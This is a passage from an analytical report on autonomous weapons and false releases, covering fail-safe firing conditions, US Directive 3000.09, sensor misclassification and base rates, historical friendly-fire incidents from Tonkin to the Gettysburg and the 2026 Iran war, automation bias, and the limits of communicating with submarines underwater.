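Most rows of the imaginary list are fail-safe, but the row for protected vessels is fail-deadly, probably by accident. Sensors cannot easily confirm that something is absent, because a sonar that misses a ship gives the same empty result as a sonar with no ship in range. To make that row fail-safe, engineers would have to add a test of the sonar itself. For instance, the vehicle might hold fire unless it had recently heard a known sound at the right distance. The alert level has a different flaw. Its value may be old but is never missing, so the software never applies the instruction for missing values.

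A system that holds fire whenever its data are incomplete is safer for bystanders, but it may lose the craft it is defending. On a crewed warship under missile attack, hundreds of people could die as a result. An uncrewed submarine has no one aboard, so this fail-safe design is much easier to accept there. Militaries object that an enemy could then disarm the vehicle by jamming it or by hiding one of the values it needs. A navy worried about this may be tempted to let the vehicle fire on less information, or even to make silence from headquarters one of the conditions for firing.

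### Aegis, CAPTOR and the Harpy

Machines have fired weapons under preset conditions for decades. Aegis, the American ship defence system, entered service in 1983 and links a powerful radar to computers and missiles. Its crew loads rules called doctrine statements, which set out how the system should treat a radar track of a given speed, height, range and heading. The crew also chooses a mode. In some modes, a person has to approve each launch. In Auto-Special mode, the system engages any track that fits the doctrine unless someone stops it, and the crew can block all firing with a switch.

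Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a Center for a New American Security study, sorts such arrangements by how much control a person keeps. With a human "in the loop", the machine stops and waits for approval. With a human "on the loop", it carries on unless someone intervenes. With the human "out of the loop", nobody can intervene in time. A navy could load the same eight conditions under any of these arrangements. The damage from an error would depend on how hazardous the task is and how long the machine runs before someone corrects it. An Aegis crew is on the loop, since it sits beside the switch and can intervene. The officers responsible for the submarine in the strait are out of the loop because they could not intervene in time.

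Aegis also has an easier problem. Few harmless objects fly just above the waves at twice the speed of sound, so a few measurements provide strong evidence that something is an anti-ship missile. Slower aircraft are harder to tell apart, and in 1988 the crew of an Aegis cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner by mistake. Underwater, a hostile submarine and a survey ship may both be slow sources of low noise.

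The CAPTOR mine more closely resembles the imaginary submarine. The US Navy introduced it around 1979 and has since retired it. The name is short for "encapsulated torpedo". A capsule moored in deep water held a Mk 46 torpedo and listened for passing vessels. It was designed to ignore surface ships. When it detected a submarine within range, it released the torpedo, which homed in on the target. The mine did this without a person approving the shot, although people had decided where and when to lay it.

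CAPTOR's firing conditions specified the class of contact and its distance, and its mooring fixed the area. It had no publicly known way to receive a new alert level or an order to stop, so it could have kept attacking submarines after a ceasefire. But it stayed where its owner had put it, whereas an armed vehicle moves and takes the danger with it. A navy that lays a minefield knows where the danger is and can warn others, and states agreed on rules about such warnings as early as 1907.

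The standard airborne example is the Harpy, a loitering munition that Israel Aerospace Industries developed to attack air-defence radars. A loitering munition is a small uncrewed aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target to dive into. Operators choose the area and the types of radar before launch. The Harpy then searches for matching radar signals and dives at the source without anyone approving the target.

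A radar signal is good evidence that a certain type of radar is present, weaker evidence of who owns it, and no evidence of whether the two governments agreed to a truce an hour ago. The same company's later Harop carries a camera and a data link, so an operator can look at the target and call off the attack. Customers evidently saw some value in having a person check, at least where a radio link works.

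### Directive 3000.09

The United States set out its policy on autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09, which Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The revised text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect in January 2023. It defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets with no further action by an operator. This includes "operator-supervised" weapons, which let an operator step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

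A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. A particular flotilla of enemy vessels is such a group, but a type of vessel is not. By this definition, the submarine in the strait is an autonomous weapon system, because the commanders chose a class, "hostile submarine", and left the software to find a member of it. If the commanders had told the vehicle to attack one submarine they had already identified, it would have been semi-autonomous, even with much the same software and the same torpedo.

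The distinction between the two can become unclear after an attack begins. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a particular tank formation, which scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. When the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and it is unclear whether the drones may now hunt for single tanks that seem to have come from the formation. An uncrewed submarine might take days to reach its target group, which gives the group much longer to change.

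Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Two exceptions for defensive systems matter at sea. Operator-supervised weapons that target equipment don't need senior review if they protect crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks, which is how navies use Aegis, or if they protect uncrewed vessels. A submerged vehicle that is out of contact has no supervising operator, so it shouldn't qualify for either exception. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". Waiver requests seem most likely in a crisis, when a mistake would be most dangerous.

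These officials review a weapon and its intended use, but not the settings for each patrol. A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or surroundings differ substantially from those the officials approved. Lowering the confidence threshold from 0.95 to 0.90 would probably not require a new review, though it could change the number of false releases considerably.

The policy is partly fail-safe when information is missing. A weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commanders intended must break off or get further input from an operator. An uncrewed submarine that is out of contact can only break off. But the rule protects only against a breach of the limits, and in the strait the software found that every limit was satisfied.

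A false release, as this report uses the term, is close to what the Department of Defense calls an unintended engagement. The department wants to reduce the probability and consequences of such engagements to "acceptable levels", which it does not quantify. It adds that this does not mean seeking the lowest possible risk by never engaging targets. The policy excludes mines, as the department's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) already did. An American vehicle that fired torpedoes at passing submarines on its own would therefore need senior approval, while a moored capsule that did the same would apparently need none under this directive.

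The directive requires designers to let the people in charge of a weapon exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over its use of force. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither version of the directive makes clear what level is appropriate or who will determine it. The vagueness is deliberate. According to Tan, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the right level depends on the circumstances. The text does not rule out having people exercise all their judgement before the patrol, when they write the release conditions.

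### The dispute in 2026

Early in 2026 the Pentagon asked AI companies to let it put their models to "any lawful use". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and that the Pentagon retaliated. In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

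On 5 June President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the defense secretary 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that. In a letter to Hegseth that month, Senator Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, asked how the new version would prevent attacks on American troops, and warned that adversaries might deliberately trigger incidents by manipulating systems the military had fielded hastily. Preset conditions have this weakness because an enemy who learns them can avoid meeting them or cause someone else to meet them.

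Officials and critics disagreed about what the existing policy requires. A defence official told NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The directive does not require this, and its definition of an autonomous weapon describes a machine that can act without a human operator. A writer who had worked in the Pentagon office responsible for the 2023 revision said in War on the Rocks that many people inside the Pentagon mistakenly believed autonomous weapons were prohibited. The policy allows them if the right officials approve. Tan reads the policy as meaning that the United States does not currently authorise offensive weapons of this kind, but notes that the department has never directly said that it isn't deploying them.

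*Defining Autonomy*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, argues that the definition should include software that picks targets and directs other machines to strike them. In an uncrewed fleet, a central program might choose a contact and direct a submarine to attack it. An inspector who examined only the submarine would find that it attacks only the targets it is given, and would miss the program that chooses them.

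The Senate Armed Services Committee took up some of these points in its draft of the annual defence bill, finished in June. The draft would write the review process into law and require human supervision, a means of ending an attack, fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon would also have to keep a register of failures and near misses, the Arms Control Association reports. That register could provide a measured rate of false releases, which the invented risk calculation lacked, although the public might never see it. It is unclear how a submerged vehicle could offer manual control while out of contact, and the draft, read strictly, would forbid it to fire in that state.

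Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS he was not very worried about an update because he trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons. He still thought it would be useful for Congress to write the central role of human decisions into law. The 90 days ran out on 3 September 2026, and it is not clear whether the Pentagon has issued the new version.

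### For and against writing it down

Explicit conditions have advantages over the judgement of a frightened crew. The Russian officers at Dogger Bank had heard rumours of torpedo boats and mistook fishing boats for them. A fixed list of conditions gives the same result whenever the inputs are the same, and its thresholds do not drop because somebody is tired or expects an attack. Lawyers and engineers can also read the list months in advance, argue about each line and test it on thousands of simulated contacts.

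Adding a condition to a list joined entirely by "and" can never make a launch more likely, but adding an exception can. Most armed forces keep a right of self-defence whatever their other rules, so a navy might add "or if the vehicle is under torpedo attack". The vehicle could then fire without meeting any of the eight conditions if it mistook a single noise for an incoming torpedo.

The case against lists is that the people who write them cannot foresee the crisis in which the software will apply them. Suppose that the two governments in the strait agree overnight to pull their submarines out. One submarine takes the shortest way home, which leads through the patrol area and towards the vehicle. The vehicle correctly identifies it as a hostile submarine that is getting closer. Every condition on the list is met, so the software would allow the vehicle to fire a torpedo, which would wreck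 the agreement. A captain who noticed that the submarine was running fast and noisily, as no attacker would, might guess that something had changed. The list could have included a condition for withdrawals, but only if someone had thought of it. Scharre calls this property brittleness, meaning that autonomous systems can outperform people in the conditions their designers expected but fail badly outside them.

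Officers who believe the rumours can also panic and raise the alert level or lower the confidence threshold before the vehicle sails, and the software will then apply those settings consistently for three days.

How much these objections matter depends on the setting. In 2016, Scharre thought that militaries could probably already use autonomous weapons lawfully in a few situations. One example was the undersea environment, where there are no civilians, provided that the weapon's operation was tightly limited in time and space. That is reasonable for deep water in an open war, but in a busy strait in peacetime, there are civilians on ships a short distance above, and a torpedo can climb high enough to hit them. A depth ceiling on the torpedo would have saved the survey ship, no matter how badly the classifier erred.

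### Fixed rules and learned classifiers

Most items on the imaginary list are fixed rules, so their result can be predicted for any input. Anyone can work out which distances satisfy "2 to 8 km", and testers can check the software at 1.99 and 8.01 km. Such a rule may still be badly chosen, or a faulty sensor may supply the wrong distance.

The classifier is a different kind of component, a neural network that engineers train on labelled recordings. Training adjusts a very large number of internal values until the network sorts the recordings well. The network may recognise submarines far better than any rule a person could write, but nobody can write down in a few lines which sounds will score above 0.90. The score is also not necessarily a true probability. Networks can give high scores to sounds unlike anything in their training data, as happened with the survey ship.

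Testers therefore have to estimate the error rate from samples. If a classifier makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials, they can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 3/*n*. The invented risk table assumed one false release in 10,000 encounters. To support that rate, a navy would need about 30,000 trials without an error. Simulations can provide that many trials, but they include only sounds that somebody thought to simulate. Recordings of foreign submarines preparing to attack must be very rare.

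The 3/*n* limit also holds only if the trials resemble the encounters to come. A new type of survey ship, an unusual layer of warm water, or an enemy who searches for sounds that fool the network can make those encounters differ from the trials. The Department of Defense is supposed to test for "adaptive adversaries" and unexpected behaviour, and must test again if the software changes after the first operational tests. Each retrained network is in effect a new classifier, so a navy that updates its software every month may never finish 30,000 trials on any one version.

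Fixed rules around a classifier can limit the harm from a wrong label, though they don't make the label more accurate. The patrol area, the time window and a depth ceiling restrict where and when a wrong label can lead to an attack. A cap of one torpedo per patrol would stop a vehicle from repeating its error on the same patrol.

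## How sensors mistake the harmless for the hostile

The classifier in the strait mistook a survey ship's electric motors for a hostile submarine. Engineers could train a better classifier, but it would still depend on sensor data, which at sea reveals little about a contact's identity and nothing about its intent.

### Sound, echoes and coded replies

Submarines prefer passive sonar because it only listens, so it doesn't give away their position. Underwater microphones called hydrophones pick up sound, and a computer splits it into frequencies. Rotating machinery gives off steady tones, and a propeller adds a beat. If a five-bladed propeller turns twice a second, the noise rises and falls ten times a second. An analyst or a program compares the tones and the beat with a library of recordings. But a single set of hydrophones usually gives only the direction of the sound. To estimate the distance,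 the submarine has to change course and track how the direction shifts. This can take many minutes, and the estimate will be wrong if the source turns in the meantime.

Active sonar sends out a pulse and times the echo. Sound travels through seawater at about 1,500 metres a second, so an echo that returns after eight seconds came from something 6 km away. A change in pitch shows whether the object is approaching. Rocks, wrecks, whales and dense shoals of fish also return echoes. The pulse reveals the sender to anyone listening.

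Seawater distorts the sounds that sonar picks up. Temperature, salinity and pressure change the speed of sound, so sound bends and can miss a nearby sensor but reach a distant one. In a shallow strait, it bounces between the surface and the seabed and arrives as several overlapping copies. Rain, shrimp and merchant ships add noise. A modern submarine running on batteries may be quieter than the sea around it, so a classifier has to identify it from faint fragments of sound.

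Radar hardly works underwater, but in the air it measures an object's position, height and speed well. It is much worse at identifying the object, so armed forces add a system called identification friend or foe (IFF), which sends a coded radio signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder automatically answers with the right code. A correct reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is only weak evidence that it is hostile, because the transponder may be broken, switched off or loaded with an old code, or the equipment sending the signal may be at fault.

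Merchant ships broadcast their identity and position by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which a crew can switch off or feed with false data. Submerged submarines have no practical equivalent, because transmitting would give away their position. Navies avoid attacking their own submarines mainly by assigning each one its own stretch of water. The vehicle in the strait therefore had no reliable way to get the survey ship to identify itself.

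### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 1 contact in 1,000 is hostile, and a classifier raises an alarm for 99% of hostile contacts (its sensitivity) and 1% of harmless ones (its false-alarm rate). Among 100,000 contacts, it would raise an alarm for 99 of the 100 hostile ones and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, or about 9%, would be real.

If *b* is the share of contacts that are hostile (the base rate), *s* is the sensitivity and *f* is the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)). At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 9,000, without losing any sensitivity, for 90% of alarms to be real.

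The same arithmetic applies to the score of 0.93 that the classifier gave the survey ship. Suppose engineers trained the network on equal numbers of hostile and harmless recordings, and its scores are accurate for that mixture. In that mixture, a sound that scores 0.93 is about 13 times as likely to come from a hostile submarine as from something harmless (0.93 divided by 0.07). If only 1 contact in 1,000 is hostile, the odds become 13 to 999, and the chance that this contact is hostile is about 1.3%. The commanders who set the threshold at 0.90 may have believed that it required 90% certainty.

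In a war, alarms from the same equipment are more reliable. If 1 contact in 10 is hostile, about 92% of alarms are real. A crisis also brings more warships into an area, so alarms become somewhat more credible. But officers' expectation of an attack can rise much faster than the true share of contacts that are about to attack.

A second sensor helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first one's. If it has the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate, and both sensors must agree, about 98 of the 99 real alarms and about 10 of the 999 false ones remain, so roughly 91% of the remaining alarms are real. That share falls to about half if the second sensor repeats one in ten of the first one's false alarms, and to about 10% if it repeats nine in ten. Listening to the same ship for five minutes also adds little, because whatever fooled the classifier in the first minute is probably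 still there in the fifth.

Small error rates also add up. In the invented risk calculation, there are 10,000 encounters a year and one in 10,000 leads to a false release. If errors are independent, the chance of a year without a false release is 0.9999 to the power of 10,000, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one is about 63% in a year and about 95% in three years. Errors with a common cause come in clusters. If every flaw led to ten false releases at once and the yearly average stayed at one, the chance of any false release in a year would fall to about 10%, but each flaw would release ten torpedoes.

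### Torpedoes that were not there

On 2 August 1964 North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the American destroyer *Maddox* in the Gulf of Tonkin. Two nights later, in bad weather, the *Maddox* and a second destroyer, the *Turner Joy*, picked up radar contacts that appeared and vanished. Sonar operators on the *Maddox* reported more than twenty torpedoes. Both ships swerved and fired into the dark for hours, although the *Turner Joy*'s sonar detected no torpedoes. The *Maddox* probably made the noise itself, since a hard turn at high speed makes a ship's rudder and propellers much louder. Each swerve to avoid a reported torpedo would have produced more of the sound the operators were reporting.

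The equipment picked up real sounds and echoes, and people who had survived a genuine attack two days earlier took them for another. Captain John Herrick, the commander at the scene, was the first to doubt it. Within hours he cabled that freak weather and an overeager sonar operator might explain many of the reports, and he suggested a full evaluation before any further action. Officials in Washington relied instead on intercepted North Vietnamese messages that seemed to confirm the attack. Robert Hanyok, a historian at the National Security Agency, later concluded that the agency's analysts had misread some of the messages and left out most of those that contradicted this account. The analysts already knew about the reported attack when they read the messages, so their reading was less independent than it seemed. American aircraft bombed North Vietnam the day after the reported attack, and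 on 7 August Congress authorised the president to use force.

Sweden had good reason to expect intruders after a Soviet submarine ran aground near the naval base at Karlskrona in October 1981. For more than a decade afterwards the Swedish navy hunted submarines along the coast, sometimes with depth charges, and Carl Bildt, prime minister from 1991 to 1994, complained to Boris Yeltsin about Russian intrusions. Part of the evidence was a crackling noise on hydrophone recordings. In the 1990s two marine scientists, Magnus Wahlberg and Håkan Westerberg, traced it to herring, which release gas bubbles when disturbed. Investigators attributed other recordings to swimming mink. Herring and mink do not explain every incident, and historians still dispute what the navy was chasing during its largest hunt, in 1982.

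Here too the hydrophones worked, but the navy mislabeled the sounds. A modern classifier could learn such a mistake from its training data. If engineers in 1990 had trained a network on the navy's recordings, it would have learned to classify herring as submarines. It could also have scored very well in tests, because the test recordings would have had the same wrong labels.

### The *Vincennes*, 1988

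On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a shared civilian and military airfield. According to official findings reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*, the airliner was flying slowly and climbing in a civilian corridor, but the cruiser's crew concluded that it was flying at fighter speed and descending to attack. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes case study* recounts that Captain Will Rogers waited until the airliner was 11 miles away before he authorised the missile launch. The missiles killed all 290 people aboard.

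The ship's tapes showed no data that would justify the crew's belief that the airliner was diving. An official's statement in the Los Angeles Times' *Sources Admit Humans to Blame in Iranair Downing* that "there were no problems with Aegis" is true of the radar, which measured the climb correctly, but not of how the computer handled track numbers, the labels it gives to contacts. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* describes how the computer first labelled the airliner 4474, then switched it to 4131, the number the frigate *Sides* was using, and gave 4474 to an American jet descending towards its carrier over the Gulf of Oman. When Rogers asked about 4474, his crew answered, correctly, that it was descending at 450 knots. *The Vicennes incident*, a Naval Postgraduate School study, treats this mix-up as one possible explanation for the crew's belief.

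An operator also reported a military identification code, although the airliner was sending only its civilian one. He had probably picked up a reply from an aircraft still at the airfield. The investigators called the crew's state of mind "scenario fulfillment", meaning that people who expect an attack interpret whatever they see as part of one.

Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci and Admiral William Crowe, the country's top military officer, said the mistakes did not come from negligence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Nobody was disciplined. But Carlucci announced changes to the displays that showed approaching targets, which amounts to an admission that the equipment had contributed to the mistakes. Iran accused the United States of shooting down the airliner deliberately, but the two countries did not go to war over it, and in 1996 the United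 States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million.

### The Patriot losses, 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American Patriot air-defence system twice mistook friendly aircraft for missiles. On 23 March the software of one battery classified a British Tornado returning to base as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The crew believed it was about to hit them. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen. On 2 April Patriot equipment mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile, and the interceptors killed its pilot. Between these two incidents, an American F-16 pilot's warning equipment showed that a Patriot radar was tracking him. He fired at the radar and damaged it, but nobody was hurt.

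A British inquiry found that the rules for recognising anti-radiation missiles were too broad because programmers had based them on missiles from around the world rather than those Iraq might have. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed as well. The software therefore classified the aircraft as a missile, and the crew accepted the label. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, later found that the system operated largely automatically and that operators had learned to trust it.

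According to the board's figures, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, so friendly flights outnumbered those missiles by more than 4,000 to one. Many batteries also tracked the same aircraft repeatedly. The board observed that under these conditions even a very unlikely failure could destroy a friendly aircraft.

### The *Gettysburg*, 2024

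On the night of 21–22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an F/A-18 Super Hornet that was about to land on the carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. Both aviators ejected and survived. A second missile narrowly missed another jet, and the cruiser's crew targeted a third without firing. Houthi forces in Yemen had been attacking with drones and cruise missiles that night, and the crew mistook the returning jets for more of these weapons.

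The crew of the USS *Gettysburg* had bad information when they shot down a Navy F/A-18. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* lists repeated failures of identification friend or foe (IFF) and of Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions. The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and the radar aircraft overhead had equipment problems. The Navy later found that the software fault affecting IFF extended beyond the *Gettysburg*, and it has spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies.

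Human failures made matters worse. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group and took no part in planning that day's mission. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that observers on board believed all the friendly aircraft had landed, and that the crew tagged two jets as "unknown". The watch did not know that IFF had failed, so the lack of a friendly reply, which the fault had caused, looked like evidence that an aircraft was not friendly. Investigators judged that the captain's decision to shoot was wrong, given all the information available to him.

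Official accounts differ on how much the machines were to blame. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) gives three causes: too little joint training, too little "forceful backup" from people who might have challenged the mistake, and poor cohesion in the group. It does not mention faulty equipment. The full investigation supports blaming both equipment and people, since the jet would probably have been saved if the IFF had worked or if the crew had known that theirs was broken.

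### Friendly fire in the Iran war

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and the fighting has put many automated defences to use in crowded airspace. Three American F-15E fighters went down in Kuwait on the morning of 2 March, and all six crew members survived. CENTCOM, the American command for the region, blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses" in its announcement, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). The phrase suggests ground-based missiles.

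Later reports suggest that a pilot shot down the F-15s. *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, cites sources who said that ground fire was no longer the leading theory and that at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 was probably responsible. Air Force Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (2026) states as fact that one Kuwaiti jet shot down all three F-15s. Binnie (2026), in *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns*, calls that claim uncorroborated.

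If the reports are right, a crewed Kuwaiti fighter made the kind of mistake that people usually fear from machines. A former American pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a pilot should first interrogate the other aircraft's transponder and, without a friendly reply, identify it by eye. Even then, an aircraft that is just flying along has not shown hostile intent. The Kuwaitis were on edge because an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers in their country the day before. Visual checks can also fail. In 1994 American fighter pilots over northern Iraq got no valid friendly reply from two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, flew past to look, misidentified them as Iraqi and shot them down. The visual check was not independent of the first because the pilots already suspected that the helicopters were Iraqi.

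In *Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain*, Lewis, Duitsman and Lair (2026) concluded with moderate-to-high confidence that an American-operated Patriot interceptor exploded at low altitude over a residential area on 9 March and caused most of the damage to homes there. Patriot is an automated type of defence, but this accident did not involve mistaken identity.

The latest loss, still under investigation, was an American F-16 that went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December. The pilot survived. *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz* (Pitas and Lang, 2026) reports a preliminary finding of "incorrect targeting" by another US aircraft. The military has not said whether that aircraft had a crew or how it chose its target. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* (Slayton, 2026) notes that it is unclear whether anything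 hit the F-16. *Iran war* (Abraham, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has also announced it will replace the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting".

By early December 2026, no public account had shown an automated defence selecting and destroying a friendly aircraft in this war, but the public record is limited. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) lists 81 aircraft lost or damaged up to early October and attributes three of the losses to friendly fire. It relies on news reports and official statements, and covers only American aircraft.

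### Automation bias

People who work with an automated aid tend to accept its output even when other evidence contradicts it, and to stop looking for problems it has not flagged, which psychologists call automation bias. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students monitored gauges in a simulated flight. Students without a computer aid responded correctly to 97% of the events, while those with one responded correctly to only 59% of the events it missed. When the aid gave a wrong instruction that the gauges contradicted, the students followed it about 65% of the time. Trained officers may do better than students, but they also have to make decisions under the threat of missile attack.

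In 1988, David Carlson, captain of the frigate *Sides*, saw a contact that was climbing steadily and giving off none of the electronic signals of an F-14, and he judged that it was an airliner. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, he kept his assessment to himself because he assumed that the Aegis radar on the *Vincennes* gave a better picture than his own. The crew of the *Vincennes* made the opposite mistake and trusted their radar data too little. The data were correct, and heeding them might have saved the airliner.

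Automation bias would remain in uncrewed craft where a distant operator still has to approve each shot. Scharre describes this operator as a natural fail-safe who can stop a faulty weapon before it does further damage, while a weapon without an operator might keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition. To stop a faulty weapon, the operator needs information that the machine lacks, or at least the time and confidence to doubt the machine. An operator who sees only the classifier's label and score, and approves nine out of ten false alarms, prevents only a tenth of the false releases. Many people aboard the *Gettysburg* could have acted as fail-safes, but the crew fired a second missile about a minute after the first, even though a voice on the radio had asked them to stop shooting. The battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes.

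### New conditions and deliberate deception

A classifier's operating conditions can drift away from those in which engineers tested it. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) distinguishes data drift from the broader category of model drift. In data drift, the inputs change, as when a long war alters the place where a system operates. In model drift, the link between inputs and labels may change too. For example, a new uniform can make a once-reliable sign of an enemy soldier misleading.

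A crisis in a strait would probably change both the mix of vessels there and how they behave. Merchant ships might stay away, so warships and unusual vessels would make up more of the remaining traffic. A fishing fleet might switch off its AIS transmitters and run without lights to avoid attention, which is also how a hostile vessel would behave. Engineers can retrain a network once they know about such changes, but a submerged vehicle gets very little feedback that would reveal its errors. It may get none after wrongly ignoring a submarine, and it gets none from the survivors after wrongly sinking a ship.

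Opponents can also fool sensors on purpose. In the Second World War, German submarines released chemical canisters that made clouds of bubbles, which returned a sonar echo like a submarine's. Modern warships tow noisemakers to draw torpedoes away, and navies have built small vehicles that imitate the sound of a full-sized submarine. False radio data cost even less to produce. In June 2021, AIS tracks placed the British destroyer *Defender* and the Dutch frigate *Evertsen* close to Russia's naval base at Sevastopol, while webcams showed both ships in port in Odesa.

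Most deception is meant to protect something hostile by making it look harmless or hard to find, but making something harmless look hostile creates a greater risk of accidental war. A third party could play submarine noises beneath a ferry so that an armed autonomous vehicle misclassifies it as hostile. This would be difficult to arrange, and there is no public case of anyone doing it to an autonomous weapon. An attacker can also benefit from confusion it never planned. Binnie reports that Iranian pilots claimed to have flown to Kuwait below 50 feet and in radio silence before the American F-15s were lost, and that they said their raid had confused the Kuwaitis. Their account appeared on Iranian state television and should be treated with caution.

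Deception also makes estimated error rates unreliable. An opponent who finds one sound that the network misclassifies can play it as often as he likes, and the error rate for that sound may be close to 100%.

### Whether a machine can afford to wait

In several of these cases, the crew fired partly to protect themselves. The Patriot crew thought a missile was coming for them, and the *Vincennes* crew, in the Los Angeles Times' account, "weren't about to take chances" with their ship's safety. Defenders of uncrewed weapons can reasonably reply that a machine with nobody aboard can hold fire without putting a crew at risk.

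The earlier formula for the firing threshold, *F*/(*F* + *M*), shows how much it matters whether a submarine has a crew. Suppose a submarine with 100 people aboard meets a contact that is either hostile, and certain to sink the submarine unless the submarine fires first, or a harmless ship with 20 people aboard. Counting only lives, the loss from firing on a harmless contact (*F*) is 20 and the loss from not firing on a hostile one (*M*) is 100, so the captain should fire if the chance that the contact is hostile is greater than 20/120, or about 17%. A rational captain would therefore sometimes sink a ship that was probably harmless. If the submarine has no crew, *M* is zero, and firing is justified only if the contact is certain to be hostile.

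Waiting can also produce better evidence. The vehicle in the strait could have moved to hear the contact from another angle, sent an active sonar pulse, or raised a mast to look and ask for orders. Each step might have exposed it to attack, which is why a crewed submarine would hesitate. But any of them could have provided something closer to an independent second check, and raising the mast would also have let the vehicle receive the news that the alert level had fallen.

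The reply is weaker when the machine is protecting someone else. If an uncrewed jet escorts crewed fighters, or an uncrewed vehicle guards a carrier, other people's lives still count on the *M* side of the formula. Commanders may also be unwilling to lose a vehicle that contains secret equipment, or may care more about destroying a hostile submarine than about the risk of a mistake. And an uncrewed craft that can wait won't necessarily do so. The vehicle in the strait had no one to protect, but its commanders had set it to listen for five minutes and then fire.

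## What happens when contact is lost

Headquarters lowered the alert level five hours before the vehicle in the strait sank the survey ship. Officers sent a message announcing the change, and the vehicle's receiver worked, but the vehicle was too deep to receive it. A better radio would have helped very little, because seawater absorbs the signal.

### Radio and sound underwater

Seawater conducts electricity, so a radio wave entering it creates currents that turn the wave's energy into heat. The skin depth is the distance over which a signal falls to 37% of its strength. Space Academy, an Australian educational website, gives it in metres as roughly 500/√(σ*f*), where *f* is the frequency in hertz and σ is the water's conductivity, about 4 siemens per metre in the sea. At 20,000 hertz the skin depth is about 1.8 metres, so only one part in 80,000 of the signal's strength remains 20 metres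 down. At 76 hertz it is about 29 metres, and half the signal's strength remains at 20 metres. Ordinary data links fail within a very short distance. *Low-Complexity RSS-based Underwater Localization with Unknown Transmit Power* (2026) gives a loss for Wi-Fi of up to 1,000 decibels per metre. At that upper rate, the signal's power falls tenfold with every centimetre.

Navies therefore broadcast to submarines at very low frequencies (VLF), between 3,000 and 30,000 hertz. Estimates of how deep these signals reach range from several metres (Naval Postgraduate School, *Introduction to HF and Lower Frequencies*) to a few tens of metres (Furgolle, 2026, *Autonomous Systems in the Underwater Domain*, a study for the French think tank Ifri). VLF typically carries 200 bits per second (Gast, 2019, *Evolution of VLF and LF Systems*), so a 1,000-character order would take about 40 seconds, which is fast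 enough to call off an attack. But a VLF transmitter needs an antenna far too large for a submarine, so the vehicle cannot confirm that it has received the order.

Lower radio frequencies reach deeper underwater but carry very little data. The US Navy once used a huge antenna in Wisconsin and Michigan to send extremely low frequency signals to submarines hundreds of metres down. In an early test described by Lincoln Laboratory, the submarine *Tinosa* received a twenty-character message at 0.03 bits per second, which would take nearly an hour at five bits per character. The navy used the system mainly to tell a submarine to come up to where it could receive messages faster, and closed it in 2004. Russia reportedly still has a similar system near Murmansk.

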